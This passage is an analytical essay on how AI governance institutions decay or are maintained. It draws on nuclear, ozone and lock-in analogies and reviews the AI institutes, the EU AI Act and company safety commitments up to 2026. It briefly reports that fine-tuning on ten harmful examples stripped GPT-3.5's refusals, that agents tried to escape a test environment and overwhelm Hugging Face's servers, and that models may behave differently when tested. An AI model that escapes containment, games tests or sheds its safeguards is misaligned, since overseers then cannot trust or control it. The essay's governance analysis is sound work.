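Alignment is a property of a particular model, and developers keep making new ones. Suppose companies around the world release 20 very powerful models a year, and their alignment method works 99 percent of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that all 200 models released in a decade are aligned is only about 13 percent (0.99^200). Testing each new model is a form of upkeep, and if it catches nine out of ten failures before release, the chance that no misaligned model gets out rises to about 82 percent.

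These numbers are illustrative, and failures would probably not be independent. Models that share a training method may share its faults, so a decade could pass with no failures or with many. A misaligned model might also do little harm. If the method failed only once in 100,000 models, the chance of a decade without failures would be 99.8 percent even without testers. A method that good would be close to a one-time fix for everyone who used it, though someone would still have to notice if a new way of building AI made it less reliable.

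Whether everyone would use an alignment method depends on their incentives. Every developer wants its products to follow its instructions, so a method that added little expense or delay might spread without enforcement, as a compatibility standard does. But if the method made models slower or more expensive, a firm could gain by leaving it out. Someone who wants to commit fraud also has no use for a model that refuses to help, and would want one aligned with the fraud instead. Alignment helps the people in charge of a system get what they want, so other people may still need protection from them.

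Users can also undo the safeguards a developer trains into a model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents to train OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further on ten harmful examples. The model then complied with many requests it had been trained to refuse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for this kind of training, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it can no longer monitor or recall the copies.

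### An institution that maintains itself

So far people have maintained institutions themselves, but AI might do it for them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

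Their argument starts with the limits of written constitutions, which leave many questions open that their authors can't answer once they die. An institution could instead store an AI system that had discussed the institution's purpose with the founders in great detail, or perhaps a digital copy of a founder's brain. When a new question came up a thousand years later, officials could run the stored AI or brain copy and ask it.

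Next, the record has to survive, and storing several copies can help. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of an error, and the errors are independent. The chance that a majority vote among the copies gives the wrong result is about 0.03 percent with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. Each additional pair of copies cuts the risk many times over, so the institution could keep it tiny with modest extra hardware. The same method works for computation if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer.

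A meteor or an earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also store its data, machines and AI systems in many places. If it lost one site, it could rebuild that site from the others. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy the institution.

The institution would also need staff who shared its goal. Human officials care about their own status and families, and they grow old and die. AI staff could have the institution's goal as their own. Finnveden and colleagues think this would take only a fairly easy version of alignment. The systems would not have to be smarter than humans, and because the institution would be dominant, it could use slow and expensive methods without the risk that a rival would overtake it.

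The values of AI staff might still change as they learned about the world, which Finnveden and colleagues call value drift. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested state. It could have fresh copies check the work of experienced ones, simulate crises to see how the staff would behave, and ask many copies to judge a difficult case after hearing the evidence in different orders. If some line of thought kept changing their minds, it could forbid them to think about it.

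Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. The argument assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to do so. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or weapons of mass destruction. It could survive a darkened sky by using energy sources other than the sun.

Finnveden and colleagues argue only that this is possible. They are fairly sure about the storage and the defence, but less sure that AI systems would stay aligned. They are most confident of stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution that cared only about stability could stop all economic and technological change. They put the probability that a trillion-year society is feasible at 20 percent or more.

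The argument seems weakest in the step from data to judgement. Majority voting removes errors only when they are independent, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. A thousand copies of one AI system would share whatever its designers got wrong and could all make the same mistake. Using copies with different histories would help with mistakes that came from experience, but much less with a flaw present from the start.

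Past regimes offer mixed evidence that replacing mortal officials would make a regime more stable. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Coups and wars removed many dictators before old age could, so most of the extra stability would have to come from loyal staff and the lack of rivals.

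### What this does to the case for upkeep

An institution like this would still need upkeep, but its AI staff would do it by testing one another, replacing broken machines and watching for enemies. People would only have to set it up, which would make it an important exception to the claim that people have to keep institutions working. Setting it up would still take an extraordinary amount of organised effort, given how rarely the great powers agree.

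Error correction also can't stop the world from changing around the institution, and a perfectly preserved goal leaves it more exposed to this ordinary kind of drift. A ban that listed every dangerous weapon of 2026 wouldn't cover one invented in 2126. The stored mind is meant to handle such cases by working out what the founders would have wanted. If it couldn't, the institution could keep its rules relevant by preventing all new inventions.

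Such stability could be terrible, partly because nobody could correct the founders if they were cruel or simply mistaken. An institution founded in 1700 on the moral views most governments held then would have protected slavery. Forbidding troubling lines of thought would stop moral progress as well as value drift. Finnveden and colleagues add that the AI staff might deserve moral consideration, in which case constantly resetting and testing them could be a great wrong.

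They also see possible benefits. People might want to protect basic rights permanently, or prevent anyone from locking in something worse. An institution could allow change only through voting or moral reflection. That seems a much better aim, but somebody would still have to keep the votes honest and the discussion free, and an institution that can resist every other pressure might be able to resist votes and moral reflection too.

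### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry even if nobody tries to lock anything in. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. Governments depend on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and companies depend on workers and customers. These people can strike, resign, emigrate or refuse an order, which gives those in charge a reason to treat them tolerably whatever the law requires.

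If AI does most of the work, governments will have less reason to serve the public. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, if each company or ministry replaces some of its staff because machines are cheaper. As wages shrink, governments will get more of their revenue from the owners of AI and have less to fear from a general strike. The owners can use their wealth to influence the laws, and AI may also produce much of the news and culture through which people would otherwise object. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent.

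States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what this might be like. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. One explanation is that rulers who don't need to tax their citizens don't need to bargain with them. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Existing institutions seem to matter a great deal, though no country's institutions have yet faced the loss of nearly all paid work.

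Pensioners are another possible counterexample. Most of them do no paid work, and governments still treat them well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only while officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and that AI might replace these people. This seems right, but it means the danger depends on which jobs AI takes over. A country that automated its factories and kept human judges and soldiers would be much safer than one that did the reverse.

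An AI inspector might be cheaper and more thorough than a human one, so institutions that now decay for lack of money could last longer. But human staff maintain institutions partly by objecting, whether they leak documents, complain to newspapers or resign. An AI inspectorate that did exactly what its head wanted would be very easy to capture, because anyone who wanted to corrupt it would have to win over only that one person.

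### Why AI can't simply take over from officials

Some writers expect AI to replace most of government. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier have suggested that AGI could remove the limits that human attention places on bureaucracies, through either one vast system or many AI agents that weigh trade-offs dispassionately. Farrell and Shalizi reply in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute that these writers misunderstand what bureaucracies do.

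Their main objection is that officials must constantly choose between aims that have no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, the Work Projects Administration had to weigh stimulating the American economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed. An optimiser can find the best way to reach a goal, but someone has to decide how much each goal matters. Such choices occur at every level, so the people at the top can't settle them all in advance.

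The imaginary town that lost its food inspectors could replace them with an AI system that watches every kitchen through a camera. The system would detect dirty floors at once. But if a restaurant that employs 30 people needs a month to replace its ventilation, someone must decide whether to close it. The system could make that decision, perhaps as sensibly as an inspector would. Even so, the restaurant's owner, staff and customers would have no clear reason to accept it unless the town had some way to set the system's priorities and change its decisions.

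Finnveden and colleagues argue that when an institution's values don't settle a case, a central source can make a judgement that every part of the institution then follows. This would keep the institution consistent but would not make the judgement fair, and the losers would have good reason to keep fighting over who controls the source.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that AI systems handle unusual cases badly. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which can make them worse in rare situations, and a model's output may not show that a case is unusual. They cite research by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who point out that an official can use a strange case to rethink the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned. Similarly, the political scientist Daniel Berliner argues that AI is good at sorting thousands of public comments on new rules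 into common themes, but the most useful comment may be the one that mentions something nobody had thought of.

This objection is less likely to last than the one about trade-offs, because it depends on how well models handle unfamiliar problems, and that has been improving. Human officials also miss unusual cases, especially when they are busy. If AI becomes as capable as Finnveden and colleagues assume, most of this objection disappears, but the disagreement about whose goals should count remains.

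Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI could improve bureaucracies in many ways. For example, it could translate between branches of the armed forces that use different terms for the same thing, or combine records from a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida. They tentatively predict that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope and critics fear, because nobody can say exactly which details a model leaves out. Citizens who lose out may find this as hard to explain as Chicago's farmers found grain grading.

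Expecting AI to replace officials can weaken an institution before any replacement exists. One of the two authors asked someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of those jobs anyway. Even if AI eventually takes over the work, an agency that has lost its experts will find it hard to judge whether the AI is doing it properly.

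## Whether comparisons with older technologies carry over to AI

Most of the evidence about maintaining institutions comes from boilers, banks, elections and treaties. It supports conclusions about AI only where the comparison holds, and people who have studied both AI and nuclear weapons disagree about how often it does.

### What an analogy has to show

Scientists caught the illegal use of CFC-11 because the gas leaks into air that anyone can sample. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air. The ozone treaty's success with CFC-11 is therefore little reason to expect a similar arrangement to work for AI, with companies reporting their own training runs and outside scientists watching for unreported ones.

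To argue from analogy, one has to show that a particular feature produced the outcome in the old case and that the new case has the same feature. General resemblance matters much less. The CFC-11 episode supports a warning about AI even though AI has almost nothing in common with refrigerants. The treaty members' own figures did not reveal the breach, because the people using the gas had good reason to hide it. An AI company that must report its own dangerous test results may have a similar reason to hide them.

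Copying a policy from an older technology requires the most similarity between the two cases, because everything the policy relied on must be present in the new one. A warning requires less, since it carries over whenever the cause of the old failure is present. Borrowing a concept requires even less. For example, nuclear inspectors use the concept of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb, and a negotiator working on AI could use the same idea to ask how much computing power is enough to matter. The threshold for AI would be measured in a different unit, and someone would have to keep updating it.

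### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for English-language works that mentioned AI alongside terms such as "arms control", then followed up the reference lists. The review included only works that engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI.

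The works fall into four areas. Some study the early years, when physicists knew that an atomic bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past security at the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb. He concludes that developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals close behind would leave them little time. Others study strategy between rival states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage the attempt.

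A third group of works examines possible models for international AI institutions, above all the IAEA. Most stress that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, and several propose monitoring advanced chips instead. The most recent group covers domestic safety regulation. One proposal, taken from nuclear power, would require developers to show that their risks stay below a set limit before they proceed.

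Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology is often useful even where the two differ. The comparison provides concepts, helps identify approaches that won't work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. On this view, people learn something even from finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

That seems right, but it makes the comparison very hard to fault, because policies count in its favour whether or not they transfer. The selection of works also favours the conclusion, since the review would have excluded a critic who thought the comparison misleading and drew no recommendations from it. The review therefore gives a good account of how researchers use nuclear history, but is weaker evidence about how often that history misleads them.

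### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan for controlling nuclear energy to the United Nations. An international authority would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

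An AI version of the plan could give an international authority control of advanced chips and the largest training runs. Hatz reports that one group of researchers has revived the idea of international control on this scale, while admitting that it has no modern precedent. Controlling chips might work the way controlling uranium was meant to, because only a few companies can make the best chips. But the plan also required the leading powers to hand over their most valuable technology, and in 1946 they refused.

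One warning from the plan's failure may carry over to AI better. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that no rival will see a deal as fair if it freezes somebody else's lead. They contrast the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers could agree on once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. The warning applies when a country is behind, expects to catch up, and would have to stop trying. If China sees its position in AI that way, it will probably reject an American proposal to halt development at its current level.

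But the plan may have failed for reasons other than perceived unfairness. Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote a detailed history of the episode, also blame growing Cold War hostility, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might have refused any plan.

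The practical advice depends on which explanation is correct. If unfairness was the cause, negotiators could improve their chances by offering the weaker party a share of the benefits before asking it to accept limits. If Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the terms, better drafting would have achieved nothing, and the lesson for AI would be to wait until both governments want restraint. A single failure can't show which explanation is correct, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge the problem of drawing lessons from one case.

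The Baruch Plan is better evidence about how controls begin than about how they decay, because the international authority it proposed was never created. Capable people worked hard for international control and failed, so organised effort is not enough. Timing may matter too. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed extreme, and then the opportunity passed.

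### Critics and defenders in 2026

The nuclear comparison has since spread well beyond research papers. In 2024 a commission that advises the U.S. Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting American policy when the government needs time to deal with the many threats AI could pose.

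Gibbons does find one part of the comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Both put enormous responsibility on one person. But a launch order would kill people within the hour, whereas any harm from a released model would come later, through what users do with it. Requiring a second person's consent would therefore be a fairly complete check on a reckless launch but only a partial check on a model release, because someone would still have to watch the effects and respond.

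Daley (2026) takes a more favourable view in *Proving the Negative*, which begins with a dispute over inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to go and look, and might spy while they were there. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would tolerate, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

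Daley then imagines a deal in which the United States and China must declare any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computation. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a joint office would compare these with lists of the chips each country owned. Records detailed enough to prove compliance might expose trade or military secrets. Hiding the sensitive details would protect the secrets but leave more doubt about cheating. Better AI analysis of the records would catch more violations but also uncover more secrets. Opponents at home could cite any remaining doubt to demand further checks. Daley's central claim is that improving one part of such a system can make another part worse.

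If that is right, an AI treaty would need continual renegotiation even if nobody cheated, because the same records would reveal more each year as the tools for reading them improved. This is a stronger argument for upkeep than the nuclear cases provide, since a sealed container of plutonium doesn't become more revealing with age. But Daley's deal is hypothetical, and it assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's progress. A government that expected a permanent advantage from a large lead would have no reason to join. Daley therefore calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", meaning that arms control offers ways of thinking about inspection but doesn't guarantee that the rivals will want restraint.

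Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who borrow from nuclear verification often confuse two kinds. The IAEA monitors civilian nuclear programmes inside a country, while arms control treaties let governments check one another. An agency that monitored how data centres used their chips would resemble the IAEA, while a pact between the United States and China would resemble New START. The two would need different inspectors and definitions of a breach.

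Panda and McKeon also think that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and expect the same with AI. They still advise doing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. The United States' experience with its abolished arms control agency supports them. In the notes to the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) add that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

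One warning from nuclear arms control is that an industry can capture the experts who advise on limiting it. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses a book of the same name by the historian Benjamin Wilson. In Wilson's account, some Cold War scientists advised the government, campaigned publicly for arms control and worked privately for weapons-makers, so they were recommending limits on an industry that paid them. The same risk of capture exists in AI wherever companies employ or fund the experts who advise on regulating them, even though the technologies are very different.

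### Six features compared

The table sets AI beside five older cases. A substitute here means a safer way to get most of the same benefit.

| | Print | Markets | Nuclear arms | Ozone | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Very many | Very many | Nine armed states | Few chemical makers, many users | Potentially many laboratories | Few leading developers, very many users |
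| Scarce inputs | Almost none | Almost none | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Chemical plants | Few | Advanced chips, for the largest training runs |
| Ease of detection | Easy after publication | Mixed | Fairly easy for large plants | Easy in air, slow to trace | Very hard | Data centres are visible, their work is not |
| Speed of change | Slow until recently | Moderate | Slow | Slow | Increasing | Very fast |
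| Cost of one failure | Usually small | Up to a world depression | Up to many millions of lives | Small, but it adds up | From a few deaths to a pandemic | Usually small, possibly catastrophic |
| Substitutes | Few | Few | Conventional arms, alliances | Good and cheap | Conventional arms | Narrower AI, for some uses |

The speed of AI's progress is the strongest reason to expect AI controls to need upkeep. Suppose a law covers any training run that uses 100 units of computation or more, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model that once needed 100 units needs 12.5, and the law no longer applies to it. Lawmakers could lower the limit to 12.5, but the law would then cover far more developers, and the regulator would need more staff. The halving rate is invented, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect.

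Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that people often overstate the problem of speed. Armed forces take years to work a new capability into their training and routines, so an agreement about military AI could stay relevant for longer than the pace of invention suggests. This is a fair point about armies, but it applies less well to a model that a company can offer to the public on the day it finishes testing.

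The difficulty of detecting breaches also strengthens the case for maintaining institutions. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but somebody has to examine records or chips to learn what the machines inside are doing. Late detection was enough to undo the fishery agreement, and AI could advance considerably before a slow inspectorate notices a breach.

Scarce inputs weaken the case somewhat. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that nuclear explosions and large language models both depend on finite physical inputs, which governments can control more easily than ideas. Guarding a few chip factories takes far fewer people than supervising every programmer. But this advantage ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can download them, unlike uranium, and running a model takes much less hardware than training it.

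Judged by the number of actors, the comparison with nuclear weapons fits AI developers better than AI users. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed countries, and the companies that train the most advanced models are also few. Olson's theory suggests that such a small group could monitor its own members fairly easily, as American reactor operators do. AI has many more users than developers, and controls on what users do would look more like policing fraud than counting warheads.

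The severity of a single failure affects how much upkeep is worthwhile, but not how fast institutions decay. Boiler codes improved through decades of explosions, each of which killed a limited number of people. Regulators could not learn that way from a failure that killed millions. People disagree about how much of the danger from AI comes from failures on that scale. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. If most of the harm from AI arrives slowly or in small pieces, people will have more chances to repair their institutions, but also more time to get used to the damage.

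The lack of good substitutes for the most capable AI models slightly strengthens the case for continual maintenance. Cheap replacements for CFCs reduced the temptation to cheat. A company told to stop using its most capable model has no safer model that is equally useful, so it is still tempted to cheat and inspectors are still needed. Overall, AI seems likely to need more upkeep than ozone did, and more frequent revision than any of the five older cases. The comparison of inputs and actors offers some hope that the work could be concentrated in a few places.

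### Technologies that nobody organised to control

People built institutions to govern all five older technologies, or at least seriously tried to, which may be why writers on AI chose them. Historians of regulation have little reason to study technologies that were barely regulated, such as the typewriter. If many powerful technologies came into common use with little organised control, relying on these five cases would lead readers to overestimate how much control AI needs.

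Suppose 20 new technologies caused serious alarm, and people built institutions to restrain ten of them. Eight of those ten went on to do little harm. If eight of the other ten also did little harm, the institutions made no visible difference, but if only two did, the institutions made a very large difference. We therefore can't judge how much the institutions helped by studying only the first ten technologies. Even data on all 20 could mislead, because people probably build more institutions around more dangerous technologies, which would make the institutions look less effective than they are.

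In vitro fertilisation is a useful test because Britain and the United States regulated it differently. In the 1970s, many people feared that it would harm the children conceived and lead to made-to-order babies. Britain set up a national licensing authority in 1991. The United States never did, and its main federal law on IVF requires clinics to report their success rates. The technique became routine in both countries, which is evidence that a dedicated regulator was not essential to its basic safety.

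American fertility clinics still employ licensed doctors, who answer to professional bodies and can be sued for malpractice. A technology can therefore seem to have needed no institutions when it relied on general ones that already existed. This partly answers the objection, since courts and medical boards need upkeep too. But if existing law can handle most uses of AI, new bodies are worth building and maintaining only for the dangers it handles badly, such as a harm too large for any company to pay for.

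Choosing cases by how they ended introduces a different bias. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, argues that people who turn to history in frightening times tend to choose episodes with reassuring endings, such as an arms race that the superpowers managed. Nuclear history looks like a success for deterrence and treaties partly because no one started a nuclear war, and the false alarm of 1983 suggests that luck helped. The choice of cases may therefore exaggerate both the need for institutions and how well they work. These errors don't cancel out, because someone could make both and conclude that AI needs a new agency and that the agency will be enough.

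### Systems that act

Farrell and colleagues grouped large models with print and markets and denied that the models were intelligent agents, "any more than were library card catalogs or the Web". Shalizi (2025) similarly described models as more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds.

AI systems in 2026 carry out long tasks with little supervision. Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, written for *The Economist*, acknowledge that AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics and broken into other people's websites. They also mention OpenAI agents that tried to escape a closed test environment and overwhelm the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They respond by comparing AI to the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great's conquests. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in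 motion*, explains that, in this comparison, the epic now includes vast amounts of practical knowledge and can act out its own story on the world.

On this view, a model is still not an individual mind, but it does more than supply information. The second point matters more for governance because a model, unlike a library catalogue, can break into a website, whether or not it has an inner life.

The claim about institutions holds even if AI systems are agents. Several of the institutions that Farrell and colleagues list restrain ordinary agents, such as publishers and brokers. If a company's AI agent breaks into a competitor's computers, the competitor can sue the company, much as it could if an employee had done it, which gives the company a reason to supervise its agents.

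Print and markets are less useful as guides to how controls on AI should work. Libel law is effective because a publisher can read a page before printing it and fears having to pay damages. An AI agent may take thousands of steps that nobody reads, and a fine affects its owner, not the agent. If the owner can't reliably control the agent, the threat of a fine gives the owner a reason to stop using it but no way to control it. Once someone has published a model's weights, there may be no owner a court can find.

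Unlike a boiler, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test. Testers then have to keep inventing new tests, as auditors do when an embezzler learns to evade the old ones. The closest precedents for such testing are probably the institutions that check people, such as audits and rules that stop one employee from both approving and making a payment. These are among the most labour-intensive controls that organisations have, and they work only while people keep carrying them out.

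## AI governance institutions since 2023 and how they have been kept up

Governments began setting up institutions for advanced AI in 2023, and AI companies began making safety promises that year. By December 2026 most of these arrangements had changed. Not every change is decay. People may adapt an institution's rules or methods so that it can keep doing its job, or a government may lawfully decide that it wants a different job done, even if critics dislike the new aim. To tell decay from other changes, it helps to check whether an earlier protection still existed after the change and, if it didn't, whether someone entitled to give it up did so openly.

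| Arrangement | Began | Main job | Legal basis | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Test models, research risks and safeguards | None of its own (part of a ministry) | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | November 2023 | Test models, develop standards | None of its own (part of a standards agency) | None |
| International network of such institutes | May 2024 | Compare and improve testing methods | Joint statement | None |
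| AI summits | November 2023 | Agree on shared aims | Declarations | None |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | Set rules for AI sold or used in the EU | EU law | Fines |
| UN scientific panel | August 2025 | Summarise the evidence every year | General Assembly resolution | None |

### Two institutes that dropped the word "safety"

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes a shift from making AI reliable and ethical to fighting crime. Jennings-Trace's *UK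 renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quotes an official statement that the institute's work "won't change".

Later events mostly support the official statement. The AI Security Institute received £240 million in the 2025 spending review (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*), and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October 2026. It has more than 100 technical staff. In late November its directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a warning (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee, and the transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*) includes the directors' highly uncertain belief that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Loss of control was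 one of the institute's original subjects. The name change was therefore an adaptation that kept the old work going and may have made it easier to fund.

The institute still depends on companies' consent. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, points out that Labour promised to regulate AI but then focused on attracting American investment. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. At the November hearing, the MP Liam Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. The institute can do little about such redactions because it has no legal powers.

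The American institute began under President Biden inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute continued. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie welcomed this in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the same core mission under a new name. But the mission had changed somewhat. NIST now lists among CAISI's duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This was a lawful change of policy by a new government that had openly said it wanted less regulation.

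The changes at CAISI in 2026 look more like decay. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to allow publication (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The ban was apparently not total, since NIST's website lists a June 16 assessment of a Chinese model, published after the first press reports of the ban.

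The public lost a source of independent findings about American models, and nobody in authority explained why, though the administration could say it was moving the work to the National Security Agency (NSA), which has more experience with secrets. CAISI is also short of money. It has about $15 million this year, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP, a think tank, considers this too little for CAISI's tasks, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop.

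The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI, though CAISI may have found some and reported them privately. CAISI is thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. Of the five parts of upkeep, it has the skill but lacks the money and any means of enforcement.

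### Summits, a network, a law and a panel

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made safety promises. The third, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment. Startups Magazine reports that Britain and the United States refused to sign its agreement on transparent, safe and trustworthy AI. India hosted a fourth in February 2026, on AI's "impact". The meetings have continued and now include more countries, but they have become less effective at getting governments to act together on severe risks. The hosts chose broader subjects each time, though no government openly decided to end the work on severe risks.

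The network of institutes has done better. Its ten founding members, counting the EU as one, first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and have run joint tests of models. In December 2025 they too removed "safety" from their name, replacing it with "measurement, evaluation and science", probably to keep the Americans involved. The network's usefulness now depends partly on whether the United States still allows its companies to share models with foreign governments, which is still unclear.

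The EU AI Act is the only arrangement in the table with penalties for companies. Its bans on a few uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine the makers of such models since August 2026. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from the same month. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed new dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

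The delay had a practical reason, which was that the bodies writing the technical standards were late and companies can't follow standards that don't exist. Wilkinson and colleagues see a wider European retreat, which they attribute to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. The postponement seems best described as a lawful change of policy, because elected legislators debated it in public and set new dates. If those dates also slip, the postponement will look more like institutional decay.

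The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel is too new for neglect to have weakened it. It resembles the expert panels that advise governments under the ozone treaty, but those governments can vote to tighten the treaty's limits, and no comparable treaty exists for AI.

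### Promises the companies made

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release, protect the models' weights from theft and report publicly on their limitations. Nine more companies joined later. The promises were meant to last until laws covered the same issues. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The companies averaged about half the possible points overall, but only 17 percent for protecting weights. Actual compliance may be better, because companies got no credit for work they didn't disclose.

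These promises have weakened, though nobody withdrew them. The officials who had obtained them left office in January 2025, and the new administration did not take over checking whether they were kept.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. About a dozen companies published something by the Paris summit or soon after. The leading companies then revised their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready, and argued that stopping alone would leave the lead to less careful developers.

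Anthropic's argument has some force. The country in the fishery example reasons the same way when it won't limit its catch unless its neighbour does. But the argument also shows how little a promise to stop can guarantee while competitors remain free to continue. Companies are legally free to rewrite their own policies, and Anthropic did so openly. However, these were promises to the public and to governments, and a restraint loses most of its effect if the company can remove it when it becomes burdensome. Dropping the promise to stop was therefore decay. The regular risk reports that Anthropic promised in the same revision were an adaptation, since they give outsiders more to check.

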